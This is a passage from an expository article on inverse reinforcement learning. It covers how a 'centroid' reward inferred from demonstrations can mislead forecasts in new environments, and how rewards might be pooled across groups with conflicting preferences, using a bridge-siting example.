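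In the original environment, the best policy for the centroid is also optimal under the expert's true reward. In a new environment, the best policy for the centroid tends to repeat the expert's actions, even if they now have different results. Lazzati and Metelli found this in tests on small grids where the new environment swapped the effects of "left" and "right", and of "up" and "down". The demonstrations alone aren't enough to tell whether an expert chose "right" for its own sake or to get somewhere, and the centroid attaches the reward to the action.

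This can make the centroid a poor basis for forecasts. The patient driver, with p = 0 and q = 2, cares only about being in A. The centroid gives p = q = 1, so the bonus for choosing A is 1 and the bonus for being there, q − p, is 0. The normalisation in the last section gave the same reward, and so the same wrong forecast for γ = 0.9. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier research found that this kind of reward causes errors in new environments.

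They consider only one expert. If several experts share a reward, the averaging argument still applies to the set of rewards that fit all the experts, but the simple logarithm no longer applies. If the experts want different things, each has a separate set of rewards, and averaging across them requires deciding how much weight to give each expert.

### One policy for several groups

Suppose a city has to build a bridge at one of three sites. One group values the sites at 10, 0 and 4, and an equally large group values them at 0, 10 and 4. The table shows how three calculations score the sites.

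| Calculation | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Value to the worse-off group | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Average value, first group's numbers tripled | 15 | 5 | 8 |

Averaging favours the first two sites, and protecting the worse-off group favours the third. A pooled reward can't settle this, because the disagreement is about whose interests count and how much.

The third site is a good compromise only because the city has to choose once. If the city were instead choosing which of three bus routes to run each day, it could alternate between the first two. Each group would then average 5 a day, more than the 4 it would get from the third route.

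Tripling the first group's numbers makes site 1 the clear winner on average. With the bus routes, tripling them works against the first group under the rule that protects the worse-off group. The city would run the first group's favourite on a quarter of the days instead of half, so that both groups get 7.5, because the first group now seems to gain more from each day its favourite runs.

The groups' choices can't show whether such a tripling is correct. Rewards of 10, 0 and 4 with a temperature of 1 produce the same choices as rewards of 30, 0 and 12 with a temperature of 3. An analyst who fits both groups with λ = 1 and then compares their rewards assumes that their temperatures are equal. If the first group's choices are more random, for example because its members know the roads less well, the analyst will underestimate how much the sites matter to that group.

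Protecting the worse-off group also requires knowing each group's zero point. Adding 5 to all of the first group's values changes none of its choices and doesn't affect which site has the highest average. But the values for whichever group is worse off at each site become 0, 5 and 4, so protecting the worse-off group now favours site 2. Since behaviour identifies a reward only up to an additive constant, the analyst needs outside information about how well off each group is.

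The voting rules of Alamdari and colleagues use only rankings, which avoids both problems but ignores how strongly people feel. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, all three sites tie. They would still tie if both groups valued the third site at 9, almost as much as their favourite.

Payments could provide a common scale. An analyst who observes how each group responds to a known toll or subsidy can express the group's value for each site in money, and the temperature no longer matters. However, a richer group may be willing to pay more for the same benefit, so a city that maximised the total in money would give that group's preferences more weight.
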